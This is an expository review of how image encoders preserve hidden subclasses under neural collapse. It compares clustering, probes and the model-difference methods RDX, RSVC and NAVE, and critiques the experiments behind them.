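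Both explanations are probably partly right. The shuffling result is good evidence that clustering recovers unrelated subclasses more easily than related ones. We still don't know how much of that comes from features the network learned because of the shuffled labels.

### Neural collapse and what survives it

It may seem surprising that any subclasses survive in the activations at all. In supervised training, the loss gives no direct reward for keeping two photographs with the same label apart, and long training pushes them together. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after the network classifies practically every training image correctly. Across seven datasets and three families of convolutional network, they observed four tendencies, which they call neural collapse:

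- The last-layer activations of each class converge on their class average.
- The class averages, measured from the overall average, become equally long and equally far apart in angle. With $C$ classes, the cosine between any two approaches $-1/(C-1)$, or $-1/12$ for the 13 classes of entity-13.
- The classifier's weights for each class align with that class's average.
- The classifier ends up choosing the class with the nearest average.

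Only the first bears directly on hidden subclasses. A common measure of it is

$$NC_1=\frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right),$$

where $\Sigma_W$ describes the spread of activations around their class averages, $\Sigma_B$ describes the spread of the class averages, and $\dagger$ marks a generalised inverse. The value is roughly the spread within classes divided by the spread between them. If it reached exactly zero, all the birds would have the same activation and no algorithm could divide them into kinds.

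In practice the variation within a class only gets close to zero, and clustering within a class depends on relative distances. Suppose two broad classes are 1 unit apart, the two subclasses inside each are 0.002 apart, and photographs within a subclass vary by about 0.0001. On a plot of both classes, each class looks like a single point. But k-means run inside one class would easily separate its subclasses, because the gap between them is twenty times the variation within them.

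Yang and colleagues found this kind of hidden structure in real networks. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs: airplane and dog, automobile and frog, bird and horse, cat and ship, deer and truck. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until it collapsed by the usual measures. Then they reduced the last-layer activations to two dimensions with t-SNE and ran k-means with two clusters inside each pair. A linear classifier trained with the resulting ten groups as labels reached over 93% accuracy on the original ten-class test, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained with all ten labels. They matched the groups to class names by trying every match and keeping the best, but with only two groups in each pair, this could not produce such a high score by luck. The subclasses were still visible after 1,000 epochs.

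In another experiment they did the reverse and randomly split each CIFAR-10 class in two, giving 20 labels. The activations of the training images first formed ten groups, then moved towards 20, although traces of the original ten remained. Labels can therefore create clusters that correspond to nothing in the pictures. Those clusters depend on memorised training images, because nothing in a new photograph shows which random half it would have belonged to. This is a good reason to cluster held-out photographs, as Nguyen and Kornblith do.

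Representations of held-out photographs also collapse less. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) shows that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 collapses on its training images but not on its test images. Large datasets may prevent full collapse even in training. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that the spread within classes nearly vanished on MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, but that collapse is incomplete in current large-scale settings. *BioCLIP 2* (2025), which presents a model of living organisms trained with 952,000 classes, reports that variation within a species survived in directions at right angles to the differences between species. The paper attributes this partly to the large number of classes and partly to a loss that matches each image with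 a text description of its species.

Yang and colleagues' result also has limits. Most of their pairs are unrelated, so it is better evidence about shuffled classes than natural ones. They saw the structure in ResNet and DenseNet (another convolutional design) but not in VGG, and its strength depended on the learning rate and on weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They may have missed it in VGG partly because they examined only the last layer. In Nguyen and Kornblith's VGG-16, the subclasses separated best two layers before the output.

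Theory does not yet predict which subclasses will remain distinct after training. Most analyses of neural collapse treat the last-layer activations as points that training can place anywhere, so the content of the photographs has no effect on the result. Yang and colleagues proved, for a small network and artificial data, that two groups with the same label can end up well separated. *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (Wu and Mondelli, 2025) also takes the data into account and proves that training a three-layer network can lead to collapse. But *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) still describes the roles of depth, width and data as an open question.

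### Layers, losses and architectures

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations, with the network frozen, to find out what the layer encodes. Probes were already common when Nguyen and Kornblith trained them to predict the subclasses and compared the results with clustering. Probe accuracy rose almost steadily with depth. Cluster quality also tended to rise but fluctuated much more, even between neighbouring layers in the same block, and the layer with the highest probe accuracy did not always have the best clusters. The best clusters came from the end of the network in ResNet-50 and from the first of the three fully connected layers in VGG-16.

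The two methods can disagree because a probe learns from subclass labels which directions to use, while clustering uses them all. If one direction separates terriers from spaniels perfectly and fifty others vary with pose and lighting, a probe can rely on the first alone, but Ward's method includes all the others and may well group the dogs by pose. Poor clusters therefore show only that subclass information doesn't dominate the distances between photographs, and the network may still contain that information.

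The choice of loss also affects the clusters. Nguyen and Kornblith compared softmax cross-entropy, the usual loss in supervised training, with squared error, which penalises the squared difference between the network's outputs and their targets. On living-17, the two losses gave ResNet-50 similar clusters through most of the network, but squared error did worse in the last layers. They suspect squared error fits the training classes too closely, since earlier work found that it pulls labelled classes further apart. This would be consistent with stronger collapse, though they did not measure collapse directly.

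They then clustered other image datasets using ResNet-50s trained on the full ImageNet with nine different losses and regularisers (changes to training meant to reduce overfitting). Squared error gave the worst clusters and cosine softmax the second worst. In earlier work, ordinary softmax was the best of the nine for linear probes on new datasets, but dropout, label smoothing and sigmoid cross-entropy could all give better clusters, especially for breeds of cats and dogs. An analyst who chooses an encoder by its probe accuracy may therefore end up with worse clusters.

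Nguyen and Kornblith also conclude that vision transformers cluster less well than ResNets that perform similarly. The best AMI of any layer in their ViT-B, a medium-sized vision transformer, was lower than that of ResNet-50 on both versions of entity-13, and lower than that of VGG-16 on the shuffled version. But the networks did not perform similarly on the broad classes they were trained to recognise:

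| Network | Accuracy on entity-13 | Accuracy on shuffled entity-13 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.2% | 88.3% |
| VGG-16 | 86.3% | 76.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | 81.3% | 72.6% |

The transformer is 11 points behind ResNet-50 on the natural classes and 16 points behind on the shuffled ones. Vision transformers usually need a lot of training data, and 67,600 photographs is very little. This one also used patches 32 pixels wide, which leaves only 49 patches in a 224 × 224 photograph. A network that has trouble telling birds from reptiles is unlikely to separate kinds of bird well, whatever its architecture. The experiment shows that a ViT-B clusters poorly after training on a small dataset, but blaming the architecture would require comparing networks with similar accuracy.

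### Finer labels and unfamiliar photographs

Nguyen and Kornblith tested whether training on subclass labels makes an encoder more useful for exploring new images. They trained ResNet-50s on either broad labels or subclass labels, clustered all the photographs in each of four outside datasets, and compared the clusters with each dataset's true classes.

| Outside dataset | Classes | Overlap with ImageNet |
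|---|---|---|
| Tf_flowers | 5 flowers | Daisy only |
| UC Merced | 21 types of land use, seen from above | Possibly buildings |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 37 breeds of cat and dog | 25 breeds |
| Cars196 | 196 cars by make, model and year | General types such as "sports car" |

Training on subclass labels usually improved purity, but only slightly. The improvement was large only on Oxford Pets, the dataset that overlaps most with the training subclasses. A network that has learned to tell certain dog breeds apart can separate those breeds in new photographs, but learning to tell kinds of boat apart seems to help little with sorting flowers. None of the networks recovered the classes well on Cars196.

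From the small gains, Nguyen and Kornblith infer that most of the useful signal for unfamiliar images comes from the broad labels. Their comparison does not establish this, because much of the signal could come from the photographs, and they did not include a network trained on the same photographs without labels. Their result for BYOL, the self-supervised method, makes this plausible. After training on the full ImageNet without labels, BYOL gave purer clusters than the supervised networks trained on the smaller BREEDS datasets, even for Oxford Pets. The supervised network trained on the full ImageNet did better than BYOL on pets and cars, the two datasets with the finest classes. So labels seem to help with fine distinctions, but a larger set of photographs can make up for their absence.

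### Eight classes instead of a thousand

In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) used much broader labels, training networks on as few as two classes, and compared the results with human and monkey vision. They examined which images a network treats as similar, which is closely related to clustering, but they didn't cluster the activations.

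To make the labels, they ran 1.26 million ImageNet photographs through an existing network, often CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. They applied PCA to the outputs and split the photographs at the median of the first component, which gave two classes. Also splitting at the median of the second component gave four classes, and so on up to 64. The first component of CLIP's outputs separates natural objects from manufactured ones. With eight classes, each had about 94,000 to 221,000 photographs.

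They then trained new networks from random weights on these labels. The main network resembled AlexNet, a convolutional classifier from 2012, and they trained three copies for each number of classes. They also trained a baseline with the same architecture, photographs and procedure, but with ImageNet's 1,000 original labels.

To compare a network with a brain, Mehta and Bonner calculated how different each pair of images is within each system. If $a_i$ is the list of activations for image $i$, the difference is

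$$D_{ij}=1-\mathrm{corr}(a_i,a_j).$$

They did the same with brain responses, then measured how closely the two sets of differences agree in rank order (the Spearman correlation). A high score means that image pairs that are similar for the network are also similar for the brain. Only the choice of layer is fitted to the brain data, and they made that choice with separate images.

The brain data came from fMRI scans of eight people and electrode recordings from two macaques. The human judgements came from 4.7 million trials in which people saw three objects and picked the odd one out. Earlier researchers had used these trials to map how similar people find 1,854 kinds of object.

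Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched or exceeded the 1,000-class baseline in the higher visual areas of both species. Their advantage was larger on human judgements, which the eight-class network based on CLIP matched better than the baseline did for 82% of the objects. This network also scored higher than every existing model in the comparison, including CLIP itself and DINOv3, but those models differ in data and training procedure, and Mehta and Bonner did not test the score differences statistically. The advantage over 1,000-class training also appeared in ResNet-50, ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network) and ViT-B/16, with one training run per condition.

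CLIP learned from a vast number of captioned images, so its eight classes could pass some of that knowledge to the new network. Each label contains at most three bits, but as Mehta and Bonner acknowledge, this limit does not measure how much knowledge went into choosing the classes. The concern applies especially to one of their most striking results, in which a network trained on only 10,000 photographs with CLIP-based classes agreed better with human judgements than the 1,000-class baseline trained on about a million.

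Results with other sources of labels partly answer this. Mehta and Bonner defined eight classes by hand, using three distinctions: natural or manufactured, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. The resulting network matched the baseline on human brain responses and beat it on human judgements, though it did slightly worse than the CLIP version. Networks trained on broad WordNet classes beat the baseline on human judgements with 10 or more classes, but on brain responses only with 57. A network trained on eight classes based on raw pixels did worse than an untrained one. The choice of classes therefore matters, and using only a few does not guarantee human-like activations.

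The measure also favours broad distinctions. The 1,854 kinds of object form about 1.7 million pairs, and only about 21,000 of these, or 1.2%, pair one of the 205 living things with another. A network could fail to tell any animal from any other and lose very little of its score, provided it kept animals apart from food, tools and vehicles. In plots of the activations, the eight-class network separates such groups more clearly than the baseline does, as do human judgements.

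A network can therefore score high while separating subclasses poorly. Mehta and Bonner accept that human vision also supports fine distinctions that a few broad classes cannot teach. Nguyen and Kornblith's results on natural hierarchies suggest that these distinctions would be hard to recover from the eight-class network by clustering. Running Nguyen and Kornblith's protocol on that network, with the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the hidden subclasses, would test this directly.

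## Comparing two models by what each groups together

Clusters found separately in two encoders have no common numbering. An analyst can pair them by counting shared photographs, which works if both encoders form nearly the same groups. But suppose one encoder puts forty gulls in a single cluster, while the other has one cluster for twenty gulls on water and another for twenty gulls on land. The large cluster matches both smaller ones equally well, and whichever the analyst picks, half the gulls will seem to have changed clusters. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) needs no pairing, but it gives a single number that doesn't show which photographs the encoders group differently.

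The activations of two models can't be compared directly, since the 384 numbers from one encoder and the 2,048 from another have no common meaning. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) points out that comparing many models therefore involves aligning their activation spaces and matching thousands of features.

Comparing two sets of clusters side by side can also miss a real difference. In *Representational Difference Explanations*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) trained a small convolutional network on the 3s, 5s and 8s of MNIST and compared an early version, with 94% accuracy, to the final one, with 98%. They ran k-means on each version's representations and displayed the images nearest each centroid, as NAVE's users do to name their clusters. The two displays were indistinguishable because the digits near a centroid are easy ones that both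 versions handle alike, while the digits they handle differently lie further out.

Sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features, did worse. Their displays looked less mixed for the weaker version, which could make that version seem better. Readers can guess which display belongs to which version on the project page for *Representational Difference Explanations*.

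### Clustering the difference

Kondapaneni and colleagues instead propose RDX, which clusters the disagreement between two models. It is a form of image clustering and requires both encoders to process the same $n$ images. To find images that encoder A groups together but encoder B doesn't, RDX works as follows.

1. It computes the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between every two images, separately in each encoder.
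2. It replaces the distances with ranks. For each image $i$, the nearest other image gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and so on. This makes the encoders comparable even if one produces much larger activations.
3. It takes the difference between the two ranks of image $j$ as seen from image $i$, written $R_A^{ij}$ and $R_B^{ij}$:

$$G^{ij}=\tanh\!\left(\gamma\,\frac{R_A^{ij}-R_B^{ij}}{\min(R_A^{ij},R_B^{ij})}\right).$$

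4. It turns the difference into an affinity, $F^{ij}=e^{-\beta G^{ij}}$, and averages $F^{ij}$ with $F^{ji}$. The affinity is above 1 for images that are closer in A, below 1 for images that are closer in B, and 1 where the encoders agree.
5. It runs spectral clustering, which divides the images so that little affinity crosses between clusters while keeping the clusters reasonably balanced. To get $m$ groups it asks for $m+1$ clusters, then discards the one with the lowest average affinity, which should contain the images on which the encoders agree.
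6. From each remaining cluster it displays nine images, namely the image with the highest total affinity to its closest neighbours and those neighbours.

The division in step 3 gives more weight to disagreements about close neighbours. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\beta = 5$, values that Kondapaneni and colleagues used, a pair with rank 1 in A and rank 101 in B gets an affinity of about 148. A pair with ranks 500 and 600 also differs by 100 places but gets an affinity of only 1.1.

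Here is an invented example with four photographs: a gull on water (1), a gull on grass (2), a duck on water (3) and a lorry (4). The distances are

$$D_A=\begin{pmatrix}0&2&4&20\\2&0&5&21\\4&5&0&22\\20&21&22&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad D_B=\begin{pmatrix}0&40&20&200\\40&0&50&205\\20&50&0&210\\200&205&210&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

With $K=2$, k-means gives the same result in both encoders, the three birds in one cluster and the lorry in the other. But the first gull's nearest neighbour is the other gull in A and the duck in B. The ranks show this:

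$$R_A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&2&3\\1&0&2&3\\1&2&0&3\\1&2&3&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad R_B=\begin{pmatrix}0&2&1&3\\1&0&2&3\\1&2&0&3\\1&2&3&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Only the top rows differ, and B's distances being about ten times larger no longer affects the comparison. For the two gulls, $G^{12}=\tanh(-0.1)$, which gives an affinity of 1.65. The first gull is the second gull's nearest neighbor in both encoders, so $F^{21}=1$ and the average is 1.32. For the first gull and the duck, the same steps give 0.61 and an average of 0.80. Every other pair has an affinity of 1.

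With $m=1$, RDX forms two clusters. Of the three ways to divide the photographs into pairs, putting the gulls together and the duck with the lorry cuts the least affinity, 3.80 compared with 4.13 and 4.32 for the other two. The duck and the lorry have the lower average affinity, so RDX discards them and displays the two gulls, which A groups by species. Running RDX again with A and B swapped gives the gull and duck photographed on water, which B groups by background.

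Ranks ignore how large the distances are. If training has given hundreds of photographs of one class nearly identical representations, their ranks depend on tiny differences that could easily change in another training run. RDX might then show a large disagreement between two models that has little to do with the training recipe.

### Planted differences

To test RDX on known differences, Kondapaneni and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST with altered labels. One network learned to call every 9 a 4, and another to call every 5 a 3. They also added mirrored or upside-down digits, which kept their original labels for one network and got new labels for another. A network trained to give a digit and its mirror image the same label should mix the two, while a network trained with separate labels should keep them apart.

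The researchers judged the displays themselves and found that RDX showed the expected difference every time. When they compared the network that learned 9s as 4s with the unmodified one, k-means and non-negative matrix factorisation each showed the difference in one of six displays. When they compared the network that learned 9s as 4s with the one that learned 5s as 3s, k-means showed it in one of six and matrix factorisation in none. Neither method did better than two of six, which matrix factorisation reached on the mirrored digits.

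The comparison is somewhat unfair to k-means. Each model got three displays, so k-means apparently had to cover ten digits with three clusters. With ten clusters, k-means would probably have grouped 4s and 9s together for a network that confuses them, and an analyst would notice. RDX still has a practical advantage because it sets aside what the models share, so it doesn't need the right $K$ for the whole dataset.

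Kondapaneni and colleagues also measured success automatically with the binary success rate, which is the share of image pairs in a display that are closer in the model the display is meant to describe than in the other model. For the network that learned 5s as 3s and the unmodified one, RDX scored between 80% and 97%, depending on the direction of the comparison and the type of distance. It beat the other methods throughout, but this is weak evidence. RDX chooses its images by almost the same criterion, and Kondapaneni and colleagues tuned $\gamma$ to raise the score. They warn against relying on the score alone, because two methods can score equally well with quite different displays.

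Another test compared a model that describes each bird photograph by its scores for 112 named features with a version missing one of those scores. When the missing score was "spotted wing", RDX found groups in the reduced version that mixed spotted and plain wings, while the groups from the full version had mostly spotted ones. The test shows that RDX can detect a subtle change in a representation, but the change did not come from training.

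A more serious gap is that every MNIST network started from the same random seed, and no comparison is between two training runs of the same recipe. RDX returns its $m$ groups for any two models that aren't identical. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how often it would produce an equally convincing set of images for two networks that differ only in their random starting weights.

### DINO, DINOv2 and a fine-tuned CLIP

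Kondapaneni and colleagues then used RDX on published encoders, with 1,000 to 2,000 photographs from a few easily confused classes. Before comparing two encoders, they usually aligned them by training a matrix that transforms one encoder's activations so that their overall pattern of similarities matches the other's as closely as possible. A difference that remains after alignment is less likely to come from the encoders giving different weights to the same features. In a comparison of CLIP with a fine-tuned version, RDX found a group of maples in autumn colours that only the original CLIP seemed to form. The group no longer appeared after alignment, which suggests that the fine-tuned CLIP also encoded autumn colours but gave them less weight.

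Among ImageNet images of gibbons, siamangs and spider monkeys, the groups specific to DINOv2 mostly reflected the kind of animal, such as tan gibbons or spider monkeys in trees. The groups specific to DINO reflected the circumstances of the picture, with groups for siamangs lying in grass, distant animals among branches, animals behind fencing, and blurry images taken through glass or from video. Among images of mittens, socks and Christmas stockings, DINO had a group of children with Christmas decorations. The groups also provide information about the dataset that might not be clear from the labels alone, such as how many of the gibbon photographs come from zoos.

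DINOv2 groups gibbons more neatly than DINO, which Kondapaneni and colleagues suggest would make it better at fine-grained classification. But on the three primate classes, linear probes reached 92.1% with DINOv2 and 91.8% with DINO, so the difference in grouping hardly affected how well a classifier performed.

They also compared CLIP with a version fine-tuned on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. The comparison used four species of maple, with five displays of nine images for each model. In the fine-tuned model's displays, 43 of the 45 images belonged to the most common species in their display, a purity of 0.96, compared with 25 of 45, or 0.56, for the original CLIP. One would expect this after training with species labels. Probe accuracy also rose, from 75.2% to 79.6%.

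Probe accuracy on crows and ravens was about the same before and after fine-tuning (79.0% and 78.7%), but RDX found differences between the two models. The original CLIP had groups for footprints and for flocks, while the fine-tuned model separated ravens in natural landscapes from crows in towns. Fine-tuning can evidently change how an encoder groups images without making it more useful for telling the classes apart.

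These results are weaker because Kondapaneni and colleagues used training photographs whenever the images came from an existing dataset. They reasoned that RDX itself involves no training, but the encoders were trained, so some of the groups may depend on memorised images, like those from the randomly split CIFAR-10 classes. The maple images came from the iNaturalist website, so some may have been used for fine-tuning.

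### Predicting one model's concepts from the other

RDX shows which images are closer together in one model than in the other, but even after alignment it can't establish that the other model lacks the relevant information. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) introduced an earlier method, RSVC, which tests this more directly and works on one class at a time.

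1. For each model, RSVC takes photographs that the model assigned to the class, whether correctly or not. It cuts each photograph into 16 patches, enlarges them, and runs every patch through the encoder as if it were a whole image.
2. It factorises the activations as $A_1 \approx U_1W_1$. The rows of $W_1$ are ten recurring patterns, called concepts, and each row of $U_1$ gives the strength of the ten concepts in one patch.
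3. It pools the patches from both models and computes the concept strengths for all of them.
4. It trains a linear regression to predict the first model's concept strengths from the second model's activations, by minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\lVert A_2V-U_1\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert V\rVert_1.$$

The last term favours a matrix $V$ with many zeros, which limits overfitting.

5. On new photographs, it measures the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths of each concept. A correlation near 1 means that the second model contains the information, and one near 0 means that the regression could not find it.

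The factorisation is a looser form of clustering. k-means also approximates each activation from a list of patterns, its centroids, but it uses only one centroid per activation, so each row of $U_1$ would contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. RSVC, like CRAFT, allows each activation to be a mixture of patterns. The encoder processes each patch without its surroundings, so the concepts can't depend on the rest of the photograph, whereas the clusters in NAVE can.

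Steps 4 and 5 avoid the matching problem. Kondapaneni and colleagues also tried a simpler method, matching each concept to the most strongly correlated concept in the other model. If one model has a single concept for a dog's ears and snout and the other has two separate ones, neither of the two matches the single concept well, even though both models encode the same features. The regression can add the two together. As expected, the regression usually found higher similarity than the matching did.

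They tested RSVC by training two ResNet-18s on NABirds, a dataset of North American bird photographs. For one network, they added a small pink square to 70% of the common eider photographs. For the other, they added it to half of all photographs regardless of species, so it did not help predict the species. RSVC found a pink-square concept in the first network that could not be predicted from the second network's activations (the correlation was about 0). Two other eider concepts, the black and white plumage and the watery background, remained highly predictable. Both networks were shown images containing the square, so the result depends on how each had learned to use it.

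Even when a concept has low similarity, its strongest patches can look the same in both models, so RSVC also displays patches where the prediction is much too low or much too high. For example, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had a barbell concept that responded to hands lifting weights. Predictions from a small ViT were too low for people and too high for weight plates, which suggests that the ViT had no separate representation of hands on a barbell. In a check that RDX lacks, Kondapaneni and colleagues also replaced actual concept strengths with predicted ones and ran the result through the classifier. Replacing a poorly predicted concept changed the classifier's answers when the concept was important to the model, and otherwise made little difference.

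### Changing one part of the training

In a series of comparisons with one ResNet-18 trained on NABirds, Kondapaneni and colleagues changed the training in four ways.

- A new random seed gave a network with highly similar concepts.
- Leaving out 169 classes of waterbirds lowered accuracy from 34% to 25%, even after they retrained the classifier on all the birds. But there were only slightly more dissimilar concepts than with a new seed.
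- Adding Stanford Cars, a set of car photographs, made many more concepts dissimilar, in both directions. The network trained on cars had a concept for the racing stripe of a Shelby Mustang. The car concepts they found in the network trained only on birds depended mostly on colour, such as orange or yellow.
- Training on ImageNet first and then fine-tuning on the birds produced the most dissimilar concepts.

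The result for seeds is compatible with Nguyen and Kornblith's finding that separate training runs gave highly inconsistent clusters, because a regression, like a linear probe, can use information that has little effect on distances. Two runs may learn nearly the same features but weight them differently, which is enough to change the clusters. If two models cluster photographs differently, it therefore doesn't follow that one has learned something the other hasn't.

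The waterbird result suggests that a model's concepts are an unreliable guide to what was in its training set. A network trained without images of ducks can apparently learn most of the same features from other birds. But if the comparison covers concepts from all classes, the unaffected land birds could hide a larger change among the waterbirds. The drop in accuracy also shows that the network lacked something useful.

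Kondapaneni and colleagues also compared two pretraining methods, DINO and MAE. They took a ViT-B/16 encoder pretrained on ImageNet with each method and fine-tuned it on NABirds with two seeds. The average similarity between DINO and MAE was 0.80 with either seed, compared with 0.89 between the two DINO encoders. This is some evidence that the pretraining method affects the concepts more than the seed does. However, both DINO encoders began fine-tuning from the same pretrained weights, so 0.89 reflects only the variation from fine-tuning. Two DINO encoders pretrained from separate random starts might differ more, possibly as much as DINO and MAE do.

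The figures also depend on how well ten concepts summarise each model, which varies between models. Increasing the number of concepts from ten to twenty raised the number of dissimilar concepts disproportionately. The amount of dissimilarity between two models is therefore meaningful only when compared with that of other pairs analysed in the same way.

### Assigning a difference to a cause

RDX and RSVC use no information about how the models were trained, so a difference they find can be attributed to one part of the training only if the two encoders were built and trained the same way in every other respect.

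| Pair | What differs | Possible attribution |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST networks with altered labels (RDX) | Labels only | The labels, pending repeats with other seeds |
| DINO and DINOv2 (RDX) | Training images, training method, patch size, registers | None of these separately |
| CLIP and fine-tuned CLIP (RDX) | Several rounds of fine-tuning, perhaps the original training images | The later training as a whole, at most |
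| ResNet-18 with and without waterbirds (RSVC) | Waterbird classes, and the number of images and classes | The removal, but not waterbirds in particular |
| DINO and MAE, fine-tuned on birds (RSVC) | Pretraining method | The whole pretraining recipe, with the same reservation about repeats |

The comparison between the two CLIP models doesn't isolate the effect of training on iNaturalist. Kondapaneni and colleagues describe the second model as CLIP fine-tuned on iNaturalist, but the name of the checkpoint they downloaded indicates that it was first trained on LAION-2B, a large set of captioned images, then fine-tuned on two versions of ImageNet before iNaturalist. The groups that match maple species probably come from iNaturalist, because that was the round with detailed species labels. Any of the rounds could be responsible for the groups of ravens and crows, which depend on the setting.

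Removing the waterbirds also made the training set smaller. To test whether waterbirds in particular mattered, one could train another network with the waterbirds left in and the same number of other birds removed at random. The result would still apply only to the waterbirds as a group, not to individual photographs. ModelDiff, by contrast, compares models by the individual training examples each depends on.

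## How training images and objectives change the clusters

RDX and RSVC compare two models at a time, whereas Boubekki and colleagues rank several encoders by AP@50, the share of photographs in which the box around at least one cluster fits a real object. They vary the training and keep the encoder size (ViT-S) and the number of clusters ($K = 5$) fixed.

| Training of the ViT-S | VOC07, inner boxes | VOC07, outer boxes | COCO20k, inner boxes | COCO20k, outer boxes |
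|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 45.2 | 52.9 | 48.0 | 57.2 |
| Chest X-rays, with labels | 42.8 | 49.4 | 42.7 | 50.9 |
| STL-10, with labels | 44.2 | 53.5 | 51.3 | 61.5 |
| ImageNet, with labels | 68.7 | 74.9 | 64.1 | 70.0 |
| ImageNet, DINO | 62.7 | 74.3 | 60.6 | 68.4 |
| DINOv2 | 66.0 | 73.0 | 65.1 | 70.6 |

### Small photographs and chest X-rays

With inner boxes, training on ImageNet labels adds 23.5 points to the untrained baseline on VOC07, though only 9.4 points if $K$ is 3. Boubekki and colleagues describe the encoders trained on STL-10 and on chest X-rays as no better than an untrained one. That is fair for VOC07. With about 5,000 photographs, each score has a sampling error of roughly 0.7 points, so the one-point difference between STL-10 and no training could easily be chance. On COCO20k, which has four times as many photographs, the STL-10 encoder scores 3.3 points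 higher than the untrained one and the X-ray encoder scores 5.3 points lower. Those gaps are too large to be sampling error, but another training run might still change them, and the comparison seems to rest on one network per training set.

The comparison was meant to test whether an encoder lacks clusters for things it has never seen. An encoder trained without pictures of people, for example, probably won't give people their own cluster. The scores fit this hypothesis, but they also fit simpler explanations. STL-10 has 5,000 labelled photographs of 96 × 96 pixels, while ImageNet has about 250 times as many, most of them much larger. Nguyen and Kornblith's vision transformer did poorly even with 67,600 training photographs, so a ViT-S trained on 5,000 may have learned little about any object, whether or not it appeared in them. Chest X-rays are also grey and all show much the same scene.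 One could train the same encoder on 5,000 ImageNet photographs shrunk to 96 pixels to separate the effect of content from that of quantity.

AP@50 is also a poor test of which objects an encoder misses. A photograph of a person beside a car counts as a success if any cluster fits the car, even if none fits the person. STL-10 shares seven of VOC07's twenty object classes (aeroplanes, birds, boats, cars, cats, dogs and horses). If the hypothesis is right, training on STL-10 should help with those seven and not with sofas or bottles, but Boubekki and colleagues give no scores by class.

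### A woman beside a car

In the first version of the NAVE paper, Boubekki and colleagues also tested the hypothesis on one photograph, the one of a woman standing by a car. They ran NAVE on it twenty times with each of three ResNet-18s: one untrained, one trained on STL-10 and one trained on ImageNet. They filled each region with its average colour, then averaged each network's twenty maps. A pink figure appears in the averaged map if the clusters often isolate the woman.

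The untrained network's clusters show no human figure. The figure appears at both $K = 5$ and $K = 10$ with the ImageNet network, but only at $K = 10$ with the STL-10 network. (A later sentence in the paper contradicts this, saying the figure is missing at $K = 5$ for both trained networks.) The paper's explanation is that both datasets have a "car" class but only ImageNet has a "person" class.

The 1,000 ImageNet classes do not include "person", though three name people in a particular role: ballplayer, groom and scuba diver. Many people also appear in photographs with other labels, which presumably explains why one ImageNet network's barbell concept responded to hands.

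The photograph comes from STL-10's training set, so the STL-10 network was trained on this image of the woman, labeled "car". The experiment therefore can't show what happens when a network is trained without any images of people. At most, it shows what happens when no label refers to people, and even then the STL-10 network's clusters separate the woman once there are ten of them.

DINO scores 17.5 points above the untrained encoder on VOC07, which is further evidence that labels aren't necessary. All these results fit a weaker hypothesis, that an encoder needs a large and varied set of photographs to separate objects well. It is unclear whether the encoder also needs photographs of the particular object. Leaving out waterbirds had a small effect in the RSVC experiments, which counts somewhat against the original hypothesis, although other birds are a much better substitute for a duck than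 cars are for a person.

### Labels or self-supervision

Boubekki and colleagues conclude that neither labels nor self-supervision is clearly superior, and the ranking of the encoders changes with the dataset and the type of box. On VOC07 with inner boxes, the encoder trained with labels scores highest, followed by DINOv2 and then DINO (for which the paper's latest revision also gives a score of 63.1). With outer boxes, DINOv2 drops to last of the three. On COCO20k, DINOv2 comes first with either type of box.

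DINOv2 differs from the others in more than its objective. It uses patches 14 pixels wide instead of 16, which gives a finer grid, and it was trained on 142 million photographs. Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2024) left DINOv2 out of their comparison in *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* because its training data overlap with all the usual test datasets.

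That leaves the supervised encoder and DINO, which should differ only in whether they used ImageNet's labels. But the source of the supervised weights is uncertain. Boubekki and colleagues credit all their ImageNet classifiers to PyTorch, whose library of vision models had no ViT-S when the paper appeared, only base, large and huge versions. A likely alternative is timm, a collection of pretrained models. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) used supervised transformers from timm, including a ViT-S/16, that had trained on ImageNet-21k before fine-tuning on the usual 1,000 classes. ImageNet-21k has about 14 million photographs, roughly eleven times as many as DINO trained on, and, unlike the smaller set, thousands of classes for people. If the NAVE comparison used the same weights, the supervised encoder's lead can't be credited to labels alone.

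ResNet-50 avoids this problem because PyTorch supplies supervised ImageNet weights for it. DINO scores higher than the supervised encoder on VOC07, by 59.2 to 52.1 in the first version of the paper and by 63.5 to 61.2 in the latest revision. On COCO20k, both score 57.3 in the first version. PyTorch distributes two supervised ResNet-50s, trained with different recipes, and Boubekki and colleagues don't name the one they used, so this comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of labels either. Still, it gives no sign that labels help an encoder separate objects from their surroundings.

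### The transformer that scored like an untrained one

Surprisingly, a supervised ViT-B/16 scores 44.1 on VOC07, slightly below an untrained ViT-S with about a quarter as many weights. On COCO20k the two are again within a point of each other, at 48.6 and 48.0. Boubekki and colleagues suggest that the ViT-B is too large for its task and so has learned spurious concepts that make the useful information hard for NAVE to extract.

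The amount of training data is a better candidate than model size for explaining the difference. Size alone can't be the reason, because a ViT-B/14 trained with DINOv2 scores 63.8, and the supervised ViT-B/16 that Walmer and colleagues took from timm has some of the cleanest object clusters in their comparison. PyTorch's standard ViT-B/16 was trained only on the 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. If the ViT-S came from timm, it had far more training data despite being smaller, so the two networks differ in training set as much as in size.

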